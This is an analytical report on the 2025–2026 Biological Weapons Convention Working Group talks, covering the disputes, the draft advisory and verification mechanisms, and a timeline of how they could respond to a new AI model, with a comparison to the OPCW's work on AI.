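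The annual Meeting of States Parties followed on 15 December and lasted one day instead of three. Russia objected to how observers would take part, as it had in the two previous years, and the Chair suspended the meeting for consultations, which were meant to last 20 minutes but took 90. About a dozen delegations then spoke, and none explicitly supported Russia. The meeting did little more than fix the dates for 2026. Meyer used the remaining days for informal talks on the draft, since the UN had already paid for the room and the interpreters.

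### Green, yellow and white

After the seventh session, delegates worked from a colour-coded draft. They had agreed on the green text in a formal meeting and the yellow text in informal consultations. Yellow text turned green if the formal meeting confirmed it. The rest had no colour, and square brackets marked proposals that some delegations had made and others had not accepted.

Even the green text is not yet binding. Delegates agree to it *ad referendum*, a routine diplomatic procedure in which they accept each part on the assumption that they will later accept the whole. If the whole fails, they can withdraw their agreement to the parts. This makes early concessions easier, because governments can take them back if they get nothing in return, but it also means that a nearly finished draft can still fail. In August 2026, Meyer told delegates he had "no doubt" that some of them would reopen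 green text in December, according to the United Nations (2026) transcript of 20 August. If the Working Group adopts the report, the Review Conference must still adopt its recommendations and may renegotiate them.

| Date | Share of the draft | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| 12 December 2025 | About half | Green |
| 9 February 2026 | About 60% | Green and yellow |
| 13 February 2026 | 75% | Green and yellow |
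| 18 August 2026 | 90.6% | Green |
| 21 August 2026 | 93.5% | Green and yellow |

The percentages measure the amount of text, not how hard it is to agree on, so a paragraph listing the dates of past meetings counts in the same way as one on sanctions. On the last day in August, Meyer also gave a figure of 98.2%, but that included bracketed text, which is by definition in dispute.

### The sessions of 2026

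The members added the eighth session, from 9 to 13 February, at short notice to keep up momentum. They took the time from the two weeks they had planned for August. Meyer limited a first comment on any paragraph to three minutes and a second comment to two minutes.

CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) describes how the group bargained over four linked paragraphs on offers of assistance and the databases that would list them, one of the treaty's less sensitive subjects. Husham Ahmed, a Pakistani diplomat, negotiated a version that he said everyone could be "equally unhappy" with. Canada accepted it on 11 February but said that it expected flexibility on other paragraphs in return, according to the United Nations (2026) transcript. France was waiting for instructions from Paris, where its experts were busy with a G7 meeting. Russia's delegate had worked late with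 Moscow on a public holiday and wanted to come back to the wording. The group adopted all four paragraphs on 12 February.

By then Meyer was visibly frustrated, particularly when Russia described the exercise as a "first reading". Guthrie noted that several organisations had taught diplomats how scientific advice works in practice before the 2022 conference. By February 2026, perhaps only a handful of those diplomats still represented a country at the talks, and some delegates were designing an advisory body without having used one.

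The ninth session ran from 17 to 21 August. At the start, Meyer wanted to turn the yellow text green, a step that had gone fairly smoothly before, but a delegation objected to the first yellow paragraph and others followed. He asked why governments sent people to informal consultations if they would not stand by the results. He ended the day early and told delegates to go home and "think about if they want to be serious".

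From Wednesday, most of the work took place in private, in small groups on particular disputes. These groups were more productive, although some delegations had only one person available and could not follow them all. One success was a paragraph on the annual confidence-building reports. Iran and the United States both asked for more time to study it, and the meeting adopted the paragraph that afternoon. The working group then had five working days left before its mandate expired.

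### Who disagreed about what

The table sets out five of the main disputes as they stood in 2026.

| Dispute | Positions |
|---|---|
| Transfer controls and sanctions | Australia, France, Germany, Italy and the United States negotiated on one side, and Belarus, China, Cuba and Iran on the other. |
| Verification | The United States wanted to limit its scope and questioned the words "legally-binding". Many others wanted a wider scope, and China favours a binding protocol. |
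| Consensus in the new bodies | Russia was among those insisting on it. Germany and others resisted writing it into the text. |
| Money from outside the treaty's membership | The United States objected. Everyone else who spoke in the plenary debate on 18 August was in favour. |
| The Tianjin guidelines | The United States wanted to delete the reference. China, Iran and Russia wanted to keep one, in different forms. |

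In August, Meyer set aside the disputes over sanctions and consensus so that work on the rest could continue. He also set aside the related question of whether the annual Meeting of States Parties may make decisions about the new bodies.

#### Transfer controls and sanctions

CBW Events calls the old division over Article X probably the most challenging issue in the negotiation. Some importing countries still wanted to be able to challenge refused export licences, and exporting countries still wanted to keep the decision for themselves. Both sides have a reasonable case, because the same fermenter can make vaccines or anthrax.

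India and Norway led the small group on the subject. They proposed that a committee of all members discuss and report on "opportunities and obstacles" in biological cooperation. On 20 August Australia asked to replace "obstacles" with "challenges", a milder word that does not imply that anyone is blocking cooperation. Cuba, Belarus and Iran wanted to keep "obstacles" or use both words. India pointed out that the delegates had already accepted "opportunities and obstacles" on another page.

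Delegations then discussed a sentence asking governments to make their rules on transfers consistent with "the objectives and provisions" of the convention. Russia and the United States wanted a shorter version that mentioned only the convention. China wanted the sentence to refer to Article X, and Iran wanted it to cover export control regimes. Germany and Uganda preferred to keep the wording broad. France could not see how a rule could be consistent with the whole convention but not with Article X.

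The United States then proposed adding a sentence stating that national controls on transfers of equipment, materials and "scientific and technical information" are important in preventing proliferation. Belarus objected that it was unclear who would decide which controls served that purpose. This sentence could matter more for AI than any of the other disputed wording, because technical information might well include the weights of a biological design tool. A government that restricted the export of such a tool could have cited the sentence. But the speakers argued about sanctions and Article X, as their predecessors had for decades, and did not mention AI models.

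By the next day the group had agreed on most of a paragraph on restrictions by recalling what earlier Review Conferences had said. It still disagreed about the committee's report, including whether the committee "may", "should" or "will" write one. According to the United Nations transcript of the closing meeting, the United States and Germany preferred "may" and Iran wanted "will".

#### Verification

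The Working Group's members broadly agreed that the 2027 Review Conference should set up a new group to work on a verification system, which nobody expected the Working Group to design itself. They disagreed about the new group's instructions. Meyer reused a phrase from 2022, "possible legally-binding measures", which leaves open whether the measures would be binding. Some delegations replied, as they had in 2022, that no verification system works unless it is binding. Others thought a binding core could have voluntary additions. After consulting both sides in February, the Dutch diplomat Bastiaan Blaauw concluded that Meyer's original wording was the best available.

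The argument over scope matters more for AI. In February the United States proposed that the new group look only at verifying Article I, the ban itself, and Article II, which requires members to destroy any weapons they already have. Many delegations resisted. Some also wanted to verify the promises of cooperation in Article X. Others noted that other articles contain prohibitions too. Article III, for example, forbids helping others to acquire these weapons, including by supplying an AI model for the purpose. Under the American proposal, the new group would not have considered how to check for such help.

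In August, the United States again raised questions about the term "legally-binding", while India wanted any arrangements to apply equally to all members. The small group found a compromise by borrowing language from Article I on what the treaty prohibits. By the end of the week, members had agreed on almost all of the sub-paragraphs listing the new group's subjects. This is progress after 25 years of deadlock, though so far they have agreed only on what to discuss.

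#### Consensus in the new bodies

Delegations that wanted the new bodies to work by consensus argued that multilateral cooperation depends on consensus. Their opponents said the rule had become a veto. CBW Events observes that the few delegations pressing hardest for consensus in 2025 included those that had blocked it in recent years.

The rule raises a particular problem for scientific advice. Scientists use "consensus" to mean broad agreement, but diplomats use it to mean that nobody objects. If a panel of experts needed consensus in the diplomatic sense, one member could stop it from reporting that a model had acquired a dangerous capability. Many of those who wanted consensus reports accepted in February that a report could set out conflicting views, which would remove much of this risk. But the delegates still had to decide who could start an urgent study and whether one objection could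 block it.

On 21 August Pakistan presented two paragraphs on the science mechanism, and the meeting adopted them except for the words "by consensus", which stayed in brackets. When Germany asked for the same brackets in a third paragraph, Russia withdrew its support for the new version and asked to go back to Meyer's earlier text. Pakistan had to set the paragraph aside.

#### Donors and the Tianjin guidelines

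The mechanism for cooperation would have a fund. Some members had wanted compulsory contributions, but India noted in August that the talks had moved to voluntary ones in search of consensus. The fund would therefore need generous donors. One of the most likely is the European Union, which is not a party to the treaty, and the Netherlands said it was unlikely to contribute if the EU could not. The United States still objected to money from anyone but states parties. Guthrie found the US reasons unclear and suspected a change in national policy.

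A related dispute was about donors' influence. Under one proposal, a state that gave more than 10% of the fund's annual target could observe meetings of the small group running the mechanism, while an outside donor would have to give 20%. Supporters thought donors would want to see how the group spent their money. Critics thought observing the meetings would give donors too much influence, and Russia repeated its objection to letting observers speak.

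In 2022 the United States supported endorsing the Tianjin guidelines, a code of conduct for scientists put forward by China and Pakistan. In December 2025 it said it could not accept a paragraph endorsing only these guidelines, and in August 2026 it proposed deleting the sentence about them. China replied that it had already agreed to weaken "endorse" to "acknowledge" and would go no further. Iran suggested "take note". The guidelines are voluntary under any of these wordings, so the choice would not change the duties of a scientist working with AI design tools.

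### Iran, Russia and the United States

Before the August session, Guthrie named Iran and Russia as the two delegations that had raised objections in recent meetings. The two countries' ministers had met a week earlier and announced they would cooperate more closely in several forums, including the BWC.

Guthrie thinks Iran's objections have long been about substance. Iran wants the group to give all its topics equal weight, and it cares most about sanctions and access to technology. In December 2025 it also repeatedly proposed amendments that no other delegation had supported in earlier debates. It argued that week that a biological development with a significant chemical aspect belongs under the Chemical Weapons Convention rather than the BWC. If the chemical treaty's members applied the same logic in reverse, neither treaty would cover work that combines the two fields, such as work on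 toxins. Experts who met in Trieste in 2024 had singled out toxins as a possible product of AI protein design.

Russia's objections were more often procedural, but it did give reasons. It wanted the report to distinguish clearly between what members must do and what they may do. It wanted to keep aid after an attack, under Article VII, separate from ordinary cooperation under Article X. It also pressed members to consider its proposal, aimed mainly at the United States, that states report on their military laboratories abroad. Russia spoke more often than anyone else in December 2025. Guthrie, who attended, could not tell whether it wanted to improve the text or delay until time ran out.

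By August 2026 the United States was itself isolated on several points. Besides its objection to outside donors, it was the only delegation that would not join an agreement on the regional and gender balance of the scientific experts. Spain replied that keeping the phrase "gender balance" was already a concession, and Panama said that the UN had agreed on it more than three decades earlier. Uganda's delegate said it would be shocking if people met to discuss outbreaks like Uganda's without anyone from the region. The United States also would not accept the Indian and Norwegian text until it had seen the related paragraphs.

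At the end, a third government was an obstacle as well as Russia and Iran, which had delayed the group far more. None of the three gave a reason connected with AI.

### President Trump's proposal

The United States' idea about AI was to use it to enforce the treaty. In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would be "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". CBW Events reports that outsiders were unsure where the initiative had come from, but describes it as a sign that the treaty was getting more political attention.

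Guthrie read the speech as implying a system that all members would share, and he saw two difficulties with it. Governments might have to train it on classified information, which could then leak. And most AI systems cannot show how they reached a conclusion, so a state accused of cheating would have little reason to accept the result. Data is also short, because the BWC's nearest equivalent to official declarations is its annual confidence-building reports. By 9 December 2025, a record 117 states had submitted one for that year, but more than 70 had not. A model could usefully compare the reports and flag inconsistencies, but there would be none to flag if a government reported nothing or lied consistently.

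The administration explained its proposal at a side event in Geneva on 15 December 2025. Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, attended, which showed that Washington took the proposal seriously, though many aspects of it were still unresolved. In August 2026, the United States and Germany held another event, under a title more modest than Trump's promise, "Strengthening BWC Implementation with AI Tools". According to UNODA's page for the session, the speakers would discuss practical near-term uses, and later possibilities "once AI models are more mature" and better data exist. One of the speakers, Gunnar Jeremias, had briefed the Trieste meeting.

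Germany's role as co-host is the clearest sign of foreign support. China instead repeated its call, in a policy paper of 27 November 2025, for members to negotiate a legally binding protocol with an effective verification mechanism. The two ideas could be combined, since inspectors might well use AI to decide where to look. But a trustworthy system would probably need members to supply data regularly, while the United States was questioning whether verification should be legally binding and trying to narrow its scope.

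Guthrie's reports on the 2026 sessions record no American amendment on AI verification. The proposal has so far led to two side events. Even a successful system would target states that break the treaty, and it would not require developers to test their models or restrict access to them.

### Where AI came up

AI was more prominent in speeches and side events than in the negotiations. Opening the August 2026 session, Meyer mentioned recent reports that researchers had used AI to design viruses not found in nature. He said this created new security challenges as well as opportunities for medicine, and warned of a gap between what the technologies can do and the members' ability "to understand their governance and prevent their misuse". He told members that closing this gap was "precisely why our work here matters".

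On Monday of that week, UNODA and the group AI Safety Asia ran a simulation of an AI-enabled biological crisis for diplomats with no technical background. On Thursday morning, before the plenary, staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory were due to brief states on what their systems could and could not do. This was a clear improvement on August 2023, when the outside experts had mostly explained how advisory committees work. But the briefing was only 45 minutes long, at an event organised by a think tank, and the treaty gave delegates no procedure for acting on what they heard.

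In the UN transcripts of the formal debates in February and August 2026, delegates argued over assistance databases, which verbs to use in reporting duties, regional balance and the meaning of Article X. They did not mention AI in those exchanges.

AI did not visibly shape any of the disputed paragraphs. The arguments about sanctions, binding verification and consensus predate current AI models, and governments took the sides one would have predicted in 2022. The newer disputes, over donors and the Tianjin guidelines, came from changes in American policy. AI may have influenced the talks indirectly by making delegates feel that time was short. In August, for instance, they agreed that the science mechanism should report every year, not only every five years. A fast-moving technology is a good reason for annual reports, but some delegations had wanted timely reports anyway, and CBW Events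 does not attribute the change to AI.

Outside commentators increasingly judged the talks by whether they would help with AI. In September 2026, NTI wrote that scientific advances had brought the treaty to "a defining test". Two weeks before the last session, Khotcholava (2026) argued in the UNIDIR paper *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum* that new measures must cover the full range of biological threats, from AI-enabled risks to attacks on agriculture.

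### The tenth session

In his farewell remarks to the group in August, Bencini, the president of the 2022 conference, said he was optimistic about December but warned that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding" and the members would be back where they were in 2021. Guthrie doubted that many governments would pay for another four years of talks. He had heard individual delegates wonder whether a different forum might be better. He thought the obvious choice was the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of biological weapons and has no equivalent of Article X to argue about.

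Even if the group succeeded, results would not come quickly. Meyer told the August session that the group might need to find measures the 2027 Review Conference could put into effect at once. Otherwise the conference might only start another process, and members would wait until the next conference, in 2032, to act on it.

The tenth and last session opened on 7 December 2026. In a video message, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that AI and advances in biotechnology were making biology's destructive capability "more accessible, and faster to unleash than ever before", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat*. He urged the delegates to reach consensus on the report that week and to give the new mechanisms enough people and money. He had linked AI to biotechnology at the Security Council in 2023, but the governments at this session could decide whether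 the BWC would have a scientific advisory body.

The session is due to end on 11 December. The Meeting of States Parties should follow from 14 to 16 December and set the dates of the Review Conference.

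## What the draft report would create, and how it would deal with a new AI capability

If the BWC Working Group adopts its report in December 2026, the 2027 Review Conference will have to decide on a scientific advisory body, a new group on verification and a larger secretariat. The Working Group's draft of October 2025 sets out the whole plan in 33 pages. Delegates revised it repeatedly in 2026, and on 27 August the Implementation Support Unit circulated a version with all the changes from that month's session. Some of the 2025 figures are unchanged, but the staff numbers are undecided again.

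### The advisory mechanism

The science and technology advisory mechanism would have two standing bodies. Each state party could nominate one expert to the larger body, the Review Group, which would meet in Geneva for four days a year and make a first assessment of each topic. The smaller body, the Reporting Committee, would do most of the writing. It would meet twice a year for three days, study the same topics and draw up findings and recommendations. The October draft gives the committee's size as "up to 25" in one place and as exactly 25 in another. In February 2026 delegates settled on up to 25, according to CBW Events, and agreed to pay for the committee's experts out of the treaty's compulsory contributions.

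In August, the text still included the ten meeting days a year. Russia then proposed deleting a paragraph on the committee's meetings because another paragraph already covered them. South Korea objected that the committee would lose its right to meet informally online, and the delegates kept that right, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *4th Meeting, 9th Session of the Working Group*. Online meetings could be important for AI because six days a year is little time to follow a fast-moving field.

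States parties could create a temporary working group for a question that needs more time or different people. Under the October draft, the group would have at most 15 members, who may come from outside the two standing bodies, and would study one narrow subject by a set deadline.

These experts would have no "decision-making authority". They would advise on scientific developments that could pose a significant risk or strengthen the treaty, on education, and on how governments regulate science and technology. They could therefore discuss a new AI model, or a law requiring companies to test one, without a change to the October terms of reference.

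Governments would keep control of the agenda. In the October draft, the Review Conference chooses broad themes by consensus, and the annual Meeting of States Parties may assign specific topics within them. In the version Meyer read out on 18 August 2026, the Review Group discusses topics from the Review Conference and "any additional topic approved by" states parties. Three days later, delegates agreed on a paragraph about topics but had not settled whether the annual meeting may take decisions about the mechanism. Meyer also read out a passage under which the experts report to states parties "upon their request". On a strict reading, experts who noticed an alarming model would have to wait for governments to ask about it before reporting it.

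On 18 August delegates approved a sentence sending the experts' annual reports to the Review Conference for consideration, which would have slowed the reports down. Several delegates then realised they had approved it by mistake, thinking they had removed those words. The British delegate argued that a body that "saves up five annual reports for a review conference" would give much less valuable advice. Panama and Singapore also wanted advice every year, while Russia pointed out that Article XII assigns the review of science to the Review Conference. CBW Events reported that delegates reached a compromise the next day, under which the Review Group reports to states parties every year and the Review Conference receives a five-year compilation.

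Delegates agreed in August that the Review Conference would assess the mechanism's work and decide whether to renew its mandate. They left only the words "by consensus" in dispute. Even without those words, Review Conferences decide by consensus in practice, so a single government could probably end the mechanism in 2032 by blocking its renewal.

### Experts who understand AI

Under the October draft, the Reporting Committee's members would come from research institutions, universities, biological industry and defence organisations. A university computer scientist could qualify, but the list leaves out AI companies and the government institutes that test models. Governments would also have to balance regions and scientific fields across at most 25 places, so the committee might have only two or three members who know the leading models well. A temporary working group could make up for this,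 because its chair may invite specialists from industry.

Many of those specialists work for the companies whose models they would be assessing. Delegates spent much of the afternoon of 18 August debating whether experts should declare conflicts of interest, though nobody mentioned AI. Meyer doubted a declaration would achieve much if nothing happened to an expert who lied. Russia thought the nominating government should vouch for its expert, and worried that others might use accusations of bias to block the committee's work. India suggested making declarations voluntary, and Panama replied that this could undermine the mechanism.

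Canada's delegate, who has a scientific background, explained that scientists routinely declare their interests and that a declared interest does not disqualify anyone. The American delegate added that an expert with no conflicts might also have less to contribute. This argument is particularly strong for AI, because a committee that excluded everyone with ties to a developer would lose much of the available expertise. If the committee kept those ties secret, however, other governments would have good reason to distrust its findings. The delegates left the paragraph unresolved that day.

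The experts would also have no right to test a model or see a developer's results. They would depend on published evaluations and whatever a company chose to tell them. Under the October draft, they would meet in closed session, which might encourage a company to share confidential results but would make it harder for outsiders to judge the committee's reasoning.

### What the science measures ask of governments

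The October draft also contains seven paragraphs of measures on science and technology, separate from the mechanism. In four of them, states parties "are encouraged" to act, and four describe the activity as voluntary. Governments are to promote codes of conduct, share their views on new technologies, and use forecasting methods to spot technologies that could be misused. The Implementation Support Unit would gather scientists' views and might organise panels, but only "within existing mandates and available resources".

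The paragraph closest to a safeguard concerns national measures against the deliberate misuse of biology through "emerging and converging technologies". Its verb, "should", is firmer than the others, but states parties should merely "take into account national circumstances and relevant international instruments" while they develop such measures. This wording implies that they are already developing measures, and it sets no minimum. A government that required safety tests for biological design tools would be following the paragraph, but arguably so would one that studied the question and decided to do nothing.

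The October draft does not name AI anywhere. The phrase "emerging and converging technologies" surely includes it, but an official could read the whole list of measures without realising that it might concern a software company. The final measures may differ, since Meyer and the delegates later cut and amended the draft.

The section on national implementation is even milder. Under it, states parties "should be encouraged" to strengthen and update their laws on the oversight of dual-use materials, technologies and science. The WHO's long-awaited evaluation tool, available by August 2026, gives governments some practical help with this. It has versions for countries and institutions, produces a risk score and identifies priorities, according to UNIDIR (2026).

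### The verification group and the secretariat

The proposed working group on compliance and verification would be open to all states parties. Under the October draft, it would meet for 20 days a year, a figure still in brackets, and report to the 2032 Review Conference unless governments call a Special Conference sooner. Its subjects would include on-site and off-site checks, mandatory declarations, investigations of suspected breaches, and whether the treaty should have its own organisation.

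The group would consider AI under another of its subjects, scientific developments that could weaken a proposed verification measure or make a new one possible. At an event in Geneva in August, researchers presented two projects that could support verification, according to UNIDIR. The German project VERIBIO is training an AI model to detect when somebody has replaced a bacterial strain in an industrial process with one that makes a harmful agent. VERTIC, which specialises in verification, and King's College London traced possible routes from acquiring an agent to making a weapon and looked for signs that monitoring could detect. The treaty's existing annual reports did not cover some of these signs. Designing a pathogen on a computer would presumably leave even fewer signs, so the group might learn more by examining later steps, such as orders for DNA or equipment.

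The October draft also encourages governments to test verification measures with industry and send the results to the group. These trials could start well before 2032. A binding verification system would take longer, because governments would normally have to agree on a text and then ratify it.

The October draft would expand the secretariat from four staff to seven. The fourth post, which the 2022 conference created, lasts only until 2027, so the unit will shrink back to three unless members decide otherwise. One part of the draft assigns the three new posts to both mechanisms and to other new tasks, while the annex on scientific advice describes three posts as "dedicated" to the science mechanism. If these are the same three posts, either the cooperation mechanism gets no staff of its own or the science mechanism has to share its staff.

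In February 2026, delegates agreed on the staffing paragraph but left the number of new posts and the total in brackets, so the figure of seven is only a proposal. According to the United Nations (2026) transcript of 11 February, one delegation first wanted to know how many people would work on cooperation, because it wanted the two mechanisms treated equally. The staff would also have to run several databases and train officials to complete their annual reports, and the October draft does not reserve a post for someone with AI expertise.

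All of these are still proposals, so the table grades each one on the four-step scale as if the 2027 conference had adopted the October wording.

| Element | Characteristic wording | Grade if adopted | Treatment of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science measures | "encouraged", "voluntary" | Recommendation | Covered but not named |
| Advisory mechanism | "advisory and consultative functions" | Commitment, kept once the experts start work | Covered but not named |
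| Verification group | "possible legally-binding measures" | Commitment to negotiate | Possible subject, not named |
| Larger secretariat | new posts "should be created" | Commitment, kept once the unit hires staff | None |

### A model released in March 2028

The advisory mechanism is the part of the plan most likely to respond to a particular AI system. Suppose that on 20 March 2028 a company releases a model that can guide beginners through a laboratory step that defeated them with earlier models. How soon BWC members could respond depends on several assumptions, most of them generous:

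- The Working Group adopts its report in 2026, and the Review Conference adopts it in late 2027, finishing on 17 December. Where 2026 changes are not public, the October 2025 rules apply.
- The same conference appoints the first Reporting Committee. This would need a special arrangement. Under a plan that gained support in February, the mechanism's chair would draw up the list of members before the conference, but in 2027 there would be no mechanism and so no chair.
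- The Review Group holds its yearly meeting within 90 days of the Review Conference or the annual Meeting of States Parties, which takes place in mid-December. Its first meeting would be over by 16 March 2028, four days before the model's release.
- Money is available, and the committee meets in May and September.

If the 2027 conference has made AI one of its themes and the Review Group is already studying how AI affects biology, the committee can take up the model in May. The October rules allow the committee's members to add any item within their mandate to the agenda. They could finish a report for the annual meeting in December 2028, about nine months after the model's release.

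If AI isn't on the list, the committee could ask for a temporary working group. The committee's members could confer online in April, and the mechanism's chair could write to all states parties by 1 May. The proposal would then go through a silence procedure, which means it would go ahead unless a government objected by a deadline. The October draft does not set the deadline, but 30 days seems reasonable. The chair would then propose the group's members by about 15 June, and governments would have another 30 days to object.

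Delegates agreed in February 2026 on 60 days' notice before such a group meets, unless its members agree to start earlier. The group could so begin in mid-September and would have less than three months to report by December. A single government could stop the group at either of the two silence procedures.

If that happened, the subject would have to wait for the annual meeting in December 2028, assuming that members let that meeting assign topics. The Review Group would discuss it by March 2029, the committee would study it that year, and governments would receive a report in December 2029. The report might be delayed further because the August 2026 compromise routes reports through the Review Group. Germany had warned during the debate that the committee meets after the Review Group each year, so the Review Group might not be able to consider a report in time. If it had to meet before passing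 the report on, governments would not receive it until about March 2030.

| Step | AI already a topic | Temporary working group | Topic assigned by the annual meeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governments assign the topic | December 2027 | End of May 2028 | December 2028 |
| Experts begin work | May 2028 | September 2028 | March 2029 |
| Governments receive the report | December 2028 | December 2028 | December 2029 |
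| Time since the model's release | 9 months | 9 months | 21 months |

A national government could act as soon as it read the report, or earlier if the secretariat posted the findings online, as the October draft allows. Members could respond collectively in the same week only if they had already given the annual meeting the power to do so. Otherwise they would need to hold a Special Conference or wait for the Review Conference of 2032, more than four and a half years after the release. Even then, they could agree on how to interpret Article IV or urge one another to regulate such models, but they could not order a company to change a model.

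In 2026 the leading AI companies released new frontier models every few months. If a company releases one every four months, it would release two successors to the March 2028 model before the fastest report, and five before a report in December 2029. Differences between versions can matter in biology. In their review of the 2025 laboratory trial, the SecureBio researchers found that little more than a year later, models had stopped making several of the same mistakes.

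A report could still be useful after the company had replaced the model. People would still have copies if the model was open-weight, and rival developers would probably have reached the same capability by then. The experts would do better to assess what models of that kind can do than to review a single product. Choosing AI as a theme in 2027 could also save a year, because experts already studying AI would not need permission to look at a new model.

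### What advice can do without binding force

Supporters of the mechanism don't want it to have binding powers. At a discussion that UNIDIR and the Implementation Support Unit held alongside the August 2026 session, speakers with experience of other scientific advisory bodies agreed that the mechanism should remain strictly advisory and feed into the treaty's existing reviews. They also thought its reports could be more useful if they recorded disagreement openly instead of insisting on a single view. Experience with the UN Secretary-General's scientific board suggested that advice makes a difference only when someone explains it to diplomats, for example in short briefs. A brief of a few pages would also suit AI, since experts could write one between the committee's two yearly meetings.

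*The Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention* (2026), by Pugwash, an organisation of scientists concerned with arms control, treats the capacity to review science as one of three pillars of a stronger treaty, alongside institutions and verification. Bencini gave a more political reason for the two mechanisms at the closing meeting in August. According to the United Nations transcript, he called them a first step towards the solid institutional framework that the convention lacks.

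The strongest practical argument for the Review Group is that every state party could send an expert. A government that has no AI institute and cannot test AI models itself would still have its own scientist present when others discussed what a model could do. Most of the treaty's members have no such role in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

The experts could also help governments to discuss risk in the same terms. RAND, an American research organisation, has a Risk Index Observatory that grades AI-enabled biological tools, such as protein-design programs, by how risky they are. According to UNIDIR, it is meant to flag dangerous capabilities early without broadly restricting responsible research. If the committee endorsed such a scale, a regulator in one country and an exporter in another could at least agree on which tools they were discussing, while remaining free to treat those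 tools differently.

The results would probably be modest. Governments at the AI summits received increasingly serious assessments of biological risk from 2024 to 2026, yet they dropped the subject from their declarations. A BWC committee could produce equally good reports and have no more effect on policy. Its one advantage is that Article IV binds the governments that would read its reports. If a panel that included a government's own expert found that a certain model gave real help to weapon-makers, that government could no longer plausibly claim ignorance. It could still decline to regulate the model, but it would have to defend that choice to other members who had read the same findings.

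## What other institutions and AI developers put into effect in the same years

### The chemical weapons organisation

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) already has most of what the BWC's members have been negotiating over. It carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention, which entered into force in 1997. It has 193 member states, a governing council, inspectors and a Scientific Advisory Board of 25 experts. If the BWC achieved little on AI mainly because it lacks such an organisation, the OPCW should have achieved much more.

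The OPCW has far more resources than the BWC. Its members approved spending of €82.9 million for 2026, including €33.2 million for verification (OPCW, 2025). It employs about 500 people. The BWC has four staff and costs its members roughly two million dollars a year. In 2025, OPCW inspectors carried out 200 inspections of chemical industry sites in 39 countries (OPCW, *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council*, 2026).

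Even so, the OPCW is short of money. Its 2024 budget was €85.1 million (OPCW, 2024), and 32 members were behind on their contributions in November 2025. In March 2026, Director-General Fernando Arias warned that rising costs and worsening security might prevent some of the 210 industry inspections planned for that year. In October 2026, *Chemical Security Is National Security* (Koblentz, 2026) reported that the United States had halted funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons.

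#### Fourteen years of advice

The OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board took up the subject early. In 2012 it noted that chemical databases were growing and that researchers were sharing them worldwide. It discussed uses of AI at a workshop in 2017, covered AI and big data in a section of its report to the Chemical Weapons Convention's 2018 Review Conference, and held another workshop in June 2022. Six months later, the BWC's members adopted a final document that did not mention AI. This history comes from *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the report of a temporary working group under the board.

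In April 2024, Arias invited ten outside experts to The Hague to explain what AI could do in chemistry. IBM, Google DeepMind and Accenture took part, according to AiXist (2025), a consortium of non-governmental organisations concerned with AI and existential risk. In Rabat that October, Morocco and the OPCW held what they called the first global conference on AI and the chemical weapons treaty (joint statement in OPCW, 2024). The 190 participants, from 46 member states, wanted every region to benefit from AI and developing countries to use it in carrying out the treaty, according to the OPCW (2025). In June 2026, the OPCW's annual workshop in Seoul focused on AI for the first time, according to Indian Chemical News' *AI reshapes future of chemistry as global experts gather in Seoul* (2026).

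In July 2024 the OPCW also announced four awards of up to €65,000 each, funded by the European Union and the United Kingdom, for year-long AI research projects. The OPCW (2024) wanted tools for its own work, such as software to find emerging threats in documents, trace the origin of a chemical, or compare reports of chemical attacks with public information. These tools could help the OPCW catch violators, but they would not change the answers users get from commercial AI models.

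#### The working group on AI

Arias announced the temporary working group in July 2024, and it started work in January 2025 with 15 members from 14 countries. They met in person three times, held online meetings every two weeks for most of the year and heard 26 presentations. The United States and the EU helped pay for the work, and China hosted the second meeting in Shanghai. Arias did not need a consensus of governments to set the group up, whereas under the BWC's October 2025 draft any one government could stop a temporary group by objecting.

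The group's report came out in March 2026, 20 months after the announcement and 14 months after the work began. By comparison, the best case for the BWC's proposed committee, a report nine months after a model's release, looks optimistic. A narrow question about one capability should take less time than a survey of AI in chemistry, but the OPCW had an experienced board and a full secretariat to help, and the BWC's experts would have neither at first. On 10 March, members could already read the report online, but the Scientific Advisory Board had yet to adopt it formally and Arias had yet to endorse it.

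Eight of the 16 recommendations are about the OPCW's own tools, staff and training. The group wanted an AI system to digitise governments' declarations and extract the data from them, with a person checking each record. It also recommended a secure chatbot for inspectors, virtual-reality training, and hiring data scientists. The other eight are about monitoring AI, working with outside groups and helping member states.

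The group's recommendation closest to a safeguard was that the OPCW keep a list of companies selling AI tools that plan how to synthesize a given molecule, paying special attention to tools that anyone can use without verification. The group also said the OPCW "should attempt to raise awareness" among these vendors and promote better governance.

Elsewhere in the report, the group discussed three stronger measures that vendors could take: verifying users and their purposes before giving them advanced capabilities, filtering out attempts to design prohibited chemicals, and testing models for dangerous capabilities before release. The group called these "possible governance measures" and did not recommend that governments require any of them. It drew the idea of testing partly from a 2025 paper on biological AI models by Jaspreet Pannu and colleagues. The chemical treaty's experts were thus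 adapting a proposal from biology while the BWC had no standing scientific body to consider it.

Another recommendation is for the OPCW to list signs of misuse that national authorities could recognise, such as unusual patterns of queries on a synthesis platform. This is sensible, but the company running the platform would see most of those signs first, and the recommendation includes no request for companies to report them.

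The report describes cloud laboratories, where customers order experiments online and machines carry them out, and cites a RAND paper that identified 15 organisations offering such services. These laboratories could complicate BWC verification. A customer may never buy the chemicals or touch the equipment, so inspectors who follow purchases would see only part of the activity. The group thought that access controls, user records and logs of submitted jobs might become more important. Private companies hold these digital records, and the annual reports that governments already submit under the BWC are a poor substitute.

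#### What the OPCW constrains

None of this work restricts an AI model. The OPCW's rules do constrain chemical suppliers, but they are much older than its interest in AI. Members must declare plants that handle certain listed chemicals, open those plants to inspection and restrict trade in the most dangerous of the chemicals. A person who used a chatbot to plan how to make a nerve agent would still have to obtain the ingredients despite these controls.

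AI could weaken the lists, however. The working group advised the OPCW to use AI to look for new routes to known chemical weapons, particularly routes that start from chemicals the treaty does not list. The treaty bans any toxic chemical intended as a weapon, including new molecules, but declarations and trade controls depend far more than the ban does on knowing which chemicals to watch.

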